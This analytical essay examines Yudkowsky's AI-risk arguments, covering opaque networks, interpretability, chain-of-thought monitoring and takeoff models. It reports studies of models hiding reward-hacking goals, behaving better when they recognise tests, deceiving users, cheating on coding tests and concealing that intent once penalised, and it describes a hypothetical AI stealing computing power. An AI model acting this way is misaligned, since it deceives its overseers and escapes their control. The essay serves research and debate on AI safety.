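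This was a narrow retraction. Yudkowsky admitted that transformers had gone further than he expected, and concluded that he did not know what the next model could do. He did not say that scaling alone would produce AGI, and in his TED talk soon afterwards he said it might still take as many as two more large breakthroughs. He also did not retract his view that people should understand the AI they build.

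### What he had believed

In a review that Yarrow quoted under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky saw little potential in deep learning in 2008, stayed highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and had since admitted the mistake. Gwern instead recalls that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and mainly objected that they were black boxes that would be extremely hard to make safe. Gwern thinks the error was about timing, and that nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks made it too. In 2008 even the keenest supporters of neural networks had little more to show than programs that recognised handwritten digits.

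The written record gives some support to both accounts. It does not show that Yudkowsky preferred traditional symbolic AI, which he criticised at length in 2002 and rejected in 2008. Readers who recall such a preference may be confusing symbolic AI with the much larger class of methods that are not deep learning, which included his own designs. Gwern is right that the objection about safety was already there in 2008. But he is too generous in explaining the error as one of timing, because Yudkowsky was also unsure how far the method could go. In 2021, when language models could already write working code, he still doubted that a much larger one would reach human performance.

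Duncan Sabien of MIRI, answering Yarrow, argued that none of this matters much, because the conclusion never depended on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning. As Sabien understands Yudkowsky, any AI able to end wars or invent longevity technology would be very hard to make safe, however people built it. He compared Yudkowsky's guesses about architecture to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves.

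The comparison with Stockfish explains how Yudkowsky could be wrong about architecture and still be right about the danger. But it assumes that the AI will be as far above its opponents as Stockfish is, which is part of what he has to show. It also leaves out the remedy, which depended heavily on architecture. In 2001 he wanted to make AI safe through a goal system that the AI could read and correct, and in 2018 MIRI was still looking for an alternative to gradient descent. If hand-designed AI had come first, its builders might have been able to use much of this work, but the companies that built large neural networks had no use for most of it. When the search for an alternative failed, MIRI had no technical programme of similar size to replace it.

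## Opaque trained networks as a reason to expect alignment to be harder

Yudkowsky's plans of 2001 and 2002 relied on goals that both people and the AI could read, so that someone could check whether the goals survived self-modification. The companies that succeeded with deep learning built AIs whose goals, if they have any, are somewhere in billions of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a further reason for pessimism, because they think a system nobody understands is harder to align than one its designers understand.

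Few specialists dispute that trained networks are hard to understand, but they disagree about how much this adds to the danger. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) quotes Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, who compares them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, writes that opacity prevents AI from being used for some tasks, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

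### From behaviour to goals

Yudkowsky made the argument at length in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that he published in June 2022. He starts from the point that training scores a network's outputs but not its goals, because nobody knows how to measure goals. Any weights that produce the right behaviour in training will therefore score well, whatever goal lies behind that behaviour.

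Suppose a company trains an AI to write financial reports, and reviewers reward the reports they judge to be accurate. Training could produce a network that aims for accuracy or one that aims for the reviewers' approval. As long as the reviewers catch every error, both networks write the same reports and get the same scores. They would behave differently only once they could fool the reviewers or seize control of the reward signal. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI that wanted reward would kill the people who could withdraw it.

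Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he calls the only known case in which an optimisation process produced a general intelligence. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people do not make that their goal, and many use contraception.

If training cannot guarantee the right goal, builders need a way to check which goal they got. Yudkowsky argues that each of the obvious checks fails. Builders cannot read the goal from the weights, the tables of numbers he calls "giant inscrutable matrices". They cannot rely on behaviour, since an AI that understood its situation could behave well to deceive them. Training the network until a detector finds no bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. Builders also have to do their checking while the AI is too weak to be dangerous, then trust the result once it is strong.

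These points show that builders could not be sure an AI's goals were right, but not that the goals would be wrong. To argue that they would be, Yudkowsky adds that training corrects beliefs much more reliably than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training penalises, whereas nothing penalises a bad goal that fits every training case. This is a reasonable worry about goals in general, but it does not settle how often training will produce a bad goal when a good one would fit the same cases.

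Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. The difficulty, in his view, is that they will have to act before they have anything like it.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing AIs as "grown, not crafted". As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. In the book's online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number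 in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

### Collier's objection

Collier objects in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book, that Yudkowsky was equally pessimistic when he expected people to design AI by hand. By her account, he argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If he was right, how people built the original, weaker AI hardly matters. She asks why the book spends so long on how present systems are grown if its conclusion doesn't depend on that.

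Duncan Sabien told Yarrow that alignment would be hard whatever the architecture, and that deep learning makes it harder. Even if all architectures are dangerous, some can be more dangerous than others, so someone who expected a safer one should become more worried on learning that the field has adopted deep learning.

How much more worried depends on the numbers. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that in 2008 someone put the chance of failure at 80% if AGI had a legible design and 95% if it was an opaque network, and thought a legible design 75% likely. Their overall estimate would have been:

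(0.75 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.95) = 0.8375, or about 84%.

When they learn that AGI will be opaque, they should raise their probability of failure to 95%. The chance of success falls from about 16% to 5%, which is a large change even for someone who was already pessimistic. The rise in the probability of failure equals the probability they gave to a legible design multiplied by the difference between the failure rates for opaque and legible designs. If those rates are close, the news can raise their estimate very little.

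| Failure if legible | Failure if opaque | Estimate beforehand | Estimate after learning "opaque" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Collier's objection therefore limits the argument from opacity without showing that it is inconsistent. Anyone who was already nearly certain that legible designs would fail cannot also present opacity as a large part of the case for expecting failure.

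### Did Yudkowsky raise his estimate?

Yudkowsky was initially more hopeful about some AI designs than Collier's summary suggests. He expected disaster by default, but hoped that people who deeply understood an AI could make its goals stable. He already considered opaque AI unsafe in 2008, and that view seems to have changed little. But he came to expect people to build opaque AI, and nobody built the kind he had hoped for.

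His pessimism did grow. In 2013 he was still discussing how a sufficiently careful project might succeed. In April 2022, Kraus recounts, he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that survival was unattainable and that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He later told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

Opacity was only one of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism. In *AGI Ruin* he also complained that AI companies took less care than ordinary bridge engineers, and warned that within two years of the first project able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. He also said that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. MIRI had specified those agents mathematically, so this failure would have worried him even if AI had turned out to be easy to interpret.

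Yudkowsky also wrote that if people could read the thoughts of a medium-strength AI and found it was planning to kill them, they still would not know how to build a stronger one that wasn't planning to. In the supplement to their book, he and Soares say that understanding an AI's thoughts would help enormously but would not be a full solution. So by 2022, Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the second row of the table than the first. Sabien stated most clearly that deep learning itself had made alignment harder, but he stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky.

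### Whether a readable alternative existed

The comparison assumes that people could have built a legible AGI. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn challenged this assumption in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that matrices may be the most legible known route to general intelligence.

1a3orn's first argument is that general intelligence may require a huge number of simple connected units. Animals that became intelligent did so by adding neurons or packing them more tightly. Within a few years, simple neural networks overtook the specialised translation, speech and vision systems that programmers had spent decades building. 1a3orn accepts that this evidence is not proof, but asks what anyone who disagrees would predict instead.

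Digital matrices are among the easier systems of that kind to study. Researchers can copy a digital network exactly, stop it at any step, read every number, and change one to see what happens. Biological neurons fire at different times, which makes their activity much harder to follow, and measuring the strength of even one connection in living tissue or an analog device can take a lot of work.

1a3orn also thinks most of the difficulty comes from what a network has learned. People write about nearly everything, so a program that predicts human writing well has to represent much of what they write about. Any program that did this equally well would be complicated, however it was designed.

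This is persuasive about an AI's knowledge of the world, but less so about its goals. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to find the part of his AI that determined what it was trying to do, even if they couldn't understand everything it believed. That part might be small and readable even in a program with a billion facts. But no one has built a generally capable AI with such a part, so it is hard to know whether goals can be separated from knowledge in this way.

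If 1a3orn is right that there was never a legible route to AGI, then AGI was always going to be opaque, and the person in the example should have started at 95%. 1a3orn concedes that the lack of an easier alternative could be very bad news, because existing networks remain just as hard to read. The argument mostly counts against working on a replacement for deep learning, as MIRI did until 2020. To lower the estimate of danger, someone has to show that people can read or shape trained networks well enough.

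### Whether training can shape goals

Quintin Pope, who puts the risk of doom at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution is a poor guide to training. Yudkowsky points out that people evolved to want nourishing food and ended up wanting ice cream. Pope replies that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not correct the desire. He says AI developers can show a network the equivalent of ice cream during training and penalise the wrong response. Kraus adds that engineers can pause training, try clever test cases and make changes, whereas no engineer oversaw evolution.

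Collier suspects that growing AIs from human writing may make alignment easier, because that writing contains human values and ways of thinking. The book's example of an AI with strange goals is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier compares Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend and does not find its behavior especially alien. She adds that developers have largely fixed the problem, citing ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote and almost never showed such open hostility.

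Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He wrote in 2022 that words record only the surface of human thought, so a network that learns to produce them may use a very different process. He also expected fixes that work on a weak AI to fail on a much stronger one. Collier agrees that the methods that corrected Sydney's behavior may not work on more capable and autonomous systems, but thinks the book should have mentioned those methods.

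The critics have the stronger argument about evolution, since developers can respond to problems they see. But the critics' evidence is mostly about behaviour, and an AI that had learned to seek approval would also stop making threats if its developers penalised them. Well-behaved chatbots show that training can reliably produce good conduct in familiar situations, but they don't show what the networks would do when they could gain from misconduct and nobody could punish it.

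### Looking inside the network

In 2024, the research lab Transluce investigated why many language models wrongly said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Its researchers had recorded which text most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest activity was at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. They suppressed that activity, and the model answered correctly. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky recalls applauding the demonstration, but adds that a programmer could have fixed the same mistake in five lines of ordinary code.

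In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a more detailed study of one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for the model from features, which are patterns of activity that each seem to correspond to a concept, and traced how the features affected one another. In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The feature for "rabbit" became active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This is good evidence of planning that nobody had programmed and that the output alone would not have revealed. However, the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

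Another Anthropic experiment that month tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal. Researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is close to the check that Yudkowsky said people lacked. But the researchers had planted the goal by training on documents that discussed it, and the successful teams got part of their evidence from those documents, so a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find this way.

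Interpretability can also help when AIs behave well because they recognise a test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, and in some cases the model's behaviour got worse. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the researchers needed access to its internals to discover this.

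Other results were discouraging. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, the leading tool for splitting a network's activity into features, were worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team then gave the tool a lower priority. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a wider loss of confidence by 2024 and 2025, as teams that mapped the same AI got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

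Researchers can now find some concepts inside these networks, follow some chains of reasoning and occasionally discover a goal, so Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that people have no idea what happens inside them is no longer true. But researchers cannot yet examine a whole network and establish that it has no dangerous goal, and his argument requires only that inability.

### Reading what models write

Developers gained another source of evidence when they trained models to reason in writing before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is in ordinary language, so people or other AIs can monitor it. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to minimise environmental impact, and a user then asked it to minimise costs. The model wrote a plan to deceive the user, then carried it out. Someone who saw only its recommendations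 might have thought it had misunderstood the request.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers measured the benefit of reading a model's chain of thought. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it could see only the model's actions and final output. The researchers then tried penalising the first model for thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but no longer wrote about it. This result supports Yudkowsky, who predicted the effect in 2022.

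A chain of thought can also leave things out without any such pressure. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the supplement to the book, *But some AIs partly think in English* says that deceptive reasoning can also pass through other parts of a network without appearing in the text. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a visible warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it, and cite OpenAI's o1 model, which wrote to itself that it might be best to "play dumb".

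The low figures for hints probably exaggerate the problem, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Google DeepMind researchers found later in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. Present models would presumably need written reasoning to plan an escape from human control, though much stronger ones might not. In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations across 24 environments, in which monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not seem to make the reasoning much less readable at the scale OpenAI was then using.

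These results give developers a safeguard that Yudkowsky did not anticipate in his early designs or in *AGI Ruin*, but they could easily lose it. In July 2025, more than forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that further training might make models' written reasoning less readable, and that new designs might let models reason entirely in numbers. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each new model and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

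## Self-improvement over hours or weeks as the engine of takeover

An AI whose skill lies in billions of unreadable weights cannot rewrite itself as easily as a seed AI could. This affects the forecast as well as safety, because Yudkowsky relied mainly on self-rewriting to explain how one AI could outgrow the rest of the world in "weeks or hours".

### The argument of 2008

According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that he expected a process good at developing other processes to either flatline or FOOM once someone turned it on itself. He thought such a process was extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. He gave his reasons the next day in *Hard Takeoff* (2008).

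He began with two earlier optimisers, his word for anything that searches for improvements. The first, natural selection, improved hominid brains at a rate he took to be roughly linear or accelerating, but the better brains did not improve natural selection. The second was the human brain itself. People used it to accumulate knowledge at a roughly exponential or faster rate, but the knowledge did not give them better brains.

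Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. The interest stays the same every year if the investor spends it, but grows exponentially if it is used to buy more bonds. Human progress was already roughly exponential with brains that stayed the same, so he expected progress to be faster than exponential once the brains improved too. For example, he thought it would be very odd if Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept to the same schedule after the improving computers took over the research.

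The last step is the most doubtful. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out, because each improvement makes too little further improvement possible, or accelerate rapidly. Steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. Phil, a commenter, asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff if he could not predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold for people, and that most possible takeoff speeds are likewise far from human ones. Phil answered that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and would still be building parts for it afterwards, so the takeoff would start on a human timescale.

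The same disagreement had appeared ten years earlier, in a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. One writer objected that growth rates have changed sharply in the past but levels have not suddenly jumped, so history offers little support for "AI gods in a few weeks". The other replied that history was the wrong guide because a self-improving AI follows a different equation, y′ = P(y), in which its rate of progress depends on its own ability.

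Yudkowsky argued that besides rewriting itself, an AI could also improve faster by gaining computing power. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It might break into poorly defended computers on the Internet and get 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger system.

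Hanson doubted that anyone should trust a new theory so far from the cases economists had studied. Yudkowsky asked him whether Moore's Law would have kept to the same timetable if chip researchers had been running on the latest chips since 1970. Hanson pointed to his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, but Yudkowsky objected that AI workers in that paper became cheaper but never faster than people. Hanson answered that the simplest models combine the number of workers and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original number would in a hundred times as many years. He was right that the two differ, and economists who model AI research now usually include a term for the effort lost when many researchers work at once.

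One commenter under *Hard Takeoff* anticipated the difficulty that trained networks pose for a seed AI. The commenter expected most of the mind to lie in learned coefficients and connections, so an AI could still build a better successor but might not be able to improve itself.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the argument as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked whether the returns were large enough to keep this process going. He granted that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate the returns precisely, and wanted each side to state its assumed returns formally so that people could check them against history.

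Yudkowsky's illustration was the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if this factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky used this model to describe three possible futures for AI.

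In the first scenario, self-improvement fizzles because each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. People could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one. In the second, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but did not claim that Hanson had approved the description. In the third, an AI quickly improves itself by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without having to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

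Yudkowsky's evidence for the third was mainly human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain did not seem to require exponentially more natural selection. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Hanson had already objected in 2008 that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, far too small a difference to rule out diminishing returns. Even if Yudkowsky read the evolutionary record correctly, it concerns how much each round of improvement yields, and we can infer little from it about how long an AI would have to wait for each round.

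His own example shows how much the wait matters. Fermi's pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. If every neutron had come immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor, 1,200 times as fast.

### A simple growth model

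The following model shows what the size of the returns does on its own. Let I be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let t be time in years. Suppose that

dI/dt = I<sup>k</sup>

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The exponent k sets how strongly that rate depends on ability, so doubling I multiplies the rate by 2<sup>k</sup>.

| k | Ability at time t | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)<sup>2</sup> | 36 after ten years |
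| 1 | e<sup>t</sup> | exponential growth: 2.7 after one year, about 22,000 after ten |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years, infinite after one year |

The bottom row resembles a FOOM. Ability takes almost the whole year to reach 1,000, then goes from 1,000 to infinity in less than nine hours. Nobody expects a real AI to become infinitely able, so the equation has to fail before the year is up, but it might hold long enough for the AI to far surpass people.

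The model does not support the keyhole argument, though. With k = 0.9, ability reaches 1,024 after ten years without running away, and with k = 1.1 it takes ten years to run away. A fairly wide range of values of k therefore gives progress over years. These times also assume that the AI starts out improving at 100% a year. If it started at 10%, they would be ten times longer. A later commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly argued that the growth rate can take any value and that no line separates fast from slow.

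Real improvement also has limits. A commenter quoted in *Why AI May Not Foom* points out that a programmer who starts with a 25% efficient program can double its efficiency only twice. The commenter also thought that programmers get most of the gain from choosing the right general algorithm and data structures, and much less from adjusting the details.

Economists have a way to estimate the exponent for AI research. In the version that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes, ability means how efficiently an AI uses computing power. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The exponent is then

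1 + λ − β

where λ, at most 1, is lower the more that simultaneous researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster good ideas become hard to find. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β. Ord, a philosopher, notes that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence, since the AIs become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making themselves cleverer.

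Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, presented a version based on computing power in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Economists had estimated that the research effort behind Moore's Law grew 18-fold from the early 1970s, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If doubling research effort yields several doublings of computing power, and computing power can run AI researchers, each round of research makes a larger one possible. Shulman's argument requires only AIs that can do researchers' jobs, not special insight or an AI that understands its own source code. It fits the present AI industry much better than the 2008 argument, but anyone who designs better chips has to wait for factories to produce them.

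### How long each generation takes

The equation above assumes that an AI can use each tiny gain immediately. Ord thinks this assumption badly misleads people about when growth can run away, because real AIs improve in steps. Suppose that k is 2 but the AI can only apply its improvements once a year, when a new version is ready. Its ability goes from 1 to 2 after the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the next three. This is still extraordinarily fast, but in the continuous model ability reaches infinity after one year.

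Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the generation time, a term he borrows from population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. If an AI doubles its ability every three months, it improves 16-fold in a year. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 months

Each generation only doubles the AI's ability, but infinitely many generations fit into six months. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a similar calculation in 1985. If computers double in speed every two years, and computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

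A minimum generation time changes the result completely.

| Length of each generation | Improvement after one year |
|---|---|
| Always three months | 16-fold |
| Halves from three months, but never below one month | 512-fold |
| Halves from three months, but never below one week | about 2 billion-fold |
| Halves from three months without limit | infinite after six months |

Ord proves that ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without limit. Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the sum of the times is infinite, so ability never reaches infinity in finite time, even if the AI multiplies its ability by an astronomically growing number in each generation. If the nth generation takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> of a year,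 the sum is finite, and ability reaches infinity in finite time even if the gains shrink as 1/n.

Doubling time, the usual measure of speed, doesn't show this difference. An AI that doubles in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples in two seconds. If the gains per generation keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every generation still takes as long as the first.

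AI could still develop quickly under Ord's result. Although the third row of the table never reaches infinity, a two-billion-fold increase in a year would be a FOOM. But proponents of "weeks or hours" have to defend the claim that AI will either gain enormously from each generation or complete many generations very quickly, and modern AI development makes the second much harder than Yudkowsky expected.

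### Why training runs count against hours

A seed AI could have replaced one of its algorithms and started using the new one immediately. A company with a better idea for a large neural network usually has to train a new network to use it, and a full training run takes weeks or months. An AI might think of the idea in an hour, but it would still have to wait for the training to finish.

Suppose a company spends three months designing a model and three months training it, and AI then makes the design work 100 times faster. The design now takes about a day, but the whole cycle only falls from six months to just over three. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still take three months unless training also got shorter.

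AI systems might well shorten the training time between generations. An AI could find a more efficient way to train, test its ideas on small models, or adjust an existing network without starting again. Ord considers the possibility, which he credits to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, that each generation of AI makes the next one quicker to train, but he expects training time to reach a minimum.

Ord estimates that self-improvement loops take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that redesigns its own scaffold (the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions), to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and improving it leaves the model itself unchanged.

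If Ord is right, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Human research first drives exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as ability approaches a limit. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument describes the second phase, and Ord mainly adds a reason to expect that phase to end.

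A sudden jump is still possible on existing computers. Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies at far more than human speed, and Yudkowsky's AI that steals computing power would not have to train anything first. But running more copies of the same model is a one-time gain. To keep improving, the copies have to produce a better model, which requires another training run.

### AlphaGo Zero and improvement without self-rewriting

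Yudkowsky began to put less weight on self-improvement after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero result in October 2017. Given only the rules of Go, the program started with random moves and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

The program's neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure looked ahead to find better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the results of the search, which made the next search better. The program therefore learned from its own improving play, but it never changed the network's design or the learning method, which its programmers had chosen.

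In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that most of his argument for FOOM had been about self-improvement, but that the history of Go programs showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". In about two years, the programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any person, because DeepMind had improved and simplified the architecture. He also saw the result as evidence against Hanson, who had put great weight on accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero played better without the understanding of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted such fast progress and would have lost money betting against it.

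Hanson replied that he had never denied AI could progress quickly in a narrow field. Their dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple tools programmers had found that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of many tools, so finding one more would not let its owner take over. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be.

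By that test, the breadth of today's language models counts against Hanson, though the complexity he expected may lie in their weights. In the same reply, he mentioned his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. But AlphaGo Zero did little to answer his good question about one system against the rest of the world.

A computer can also play a complete game of Go in seconds and determine the winner with certainty, so AlphaGo Zero got through about 4.9 million games in its three days of training. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn it. An AI testing a new way to train large models can't run millions of full experiments in three days. Companies use similar methods for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.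 Ord thinks AI may stop improving where nobody has a clear way to score its work, even with unlimited computing power.

### Soares's account of the change

By 2022 critics were asking why MIRI had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), answered mainly by describing what other people had believed at the time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought Moore's Law would continue as before even after AI could contribute to AI research. Hanson thought human power came from culture, so a superintelligence could not outstrip humanity. Others thought AI could never get much beyond the human level. Recursive self-improvement was a reply to all of them because it gave a reason why a clever enough AI would soon leave people far behind.

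Soares and Bensinger still thought that conclusion was true and that self-improvement was a correct argument for it. The one "big update" they described was that people might stumble their way to an AGI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If the first AGI's mind is messy and complicated, it might work out how to build nanotechnology that could kill everyone before it works out how to improve itself. They still thought self-improvement had a decent chance of mattering early on.

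Soares and Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's old expectation of a seed AI as reasonable in 2003, when no approach to AI, including neural networks, worked well. They thought he had been somewhat surprised that people produced so much intelligence by relatively brute force after learning so little about it.

A reader who later reviewed the post objected that this history left out an important reason the institute had talked about seed AI, which was that it planned to build one. Its website still said so in about 2006, and in 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The institute's early strategy documents confirm that the reviewer is right. Soares and Bensinger are more convincing when they say that the conclusion can hold without the plan, since an AI could overtake people for some other reason.

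In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why AI should be so much better at improving AI than at other work. Yudkowsky had long argued that people are bad at programming because they lack a sense organ for code. Christiano pointed out that the AIs that could write code had learned to much as people do, and seemed likely to reach human level in programming at around the same time as in other fields. He therefore expected AI to speed up research slightly before speeding it up enormously, so people would see the acceleration coming. Soares replied that his view did not depend much on self-improvement. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold at which an AI can improve itself with other critical thresholds, and apologised.

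Soares's apology about the mechanism is the closest either of them came to a retraction here. In this report's terms, they kept the belief that an AI will rapidly surpass humanity but de-emphasised self-improvement as the necessary first step. A generality threshold, like the one Soares thinks separated humans from chimpanzees, has largely replaced it in the argument. The timescale has also become less precise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky as holding that the process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, but not decades.

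### AI that helps to build AI

While MIRI was coming to rely less on self-improvement in its arguments, AI companies were making it part of their plans. Ord, writing in August 2026, lists several ways AI already contributes to AI research. It has found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation inside them. It now helps write the code for new AI systems, as Anthropic has described, and runs experiments to improve them. The leading companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor.

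Anthropic also treats the loop as a possible danger. According to Willison, a programmer, the company announced safeguards that make its 2026 model Fable 5 less effective at certain work without telling the user, and linked to an article that discusses recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of the model's traffic. Willison still found the justification "pretty science-fiction" and disliked the idea of a model that silently does worse work.

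In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported an unusually clear measurement of an AI speeding up the training of its own successors. Its AlphaEvolve system, which used the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, a gap that is typical when AI speeds up one part of a long process. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of that size.

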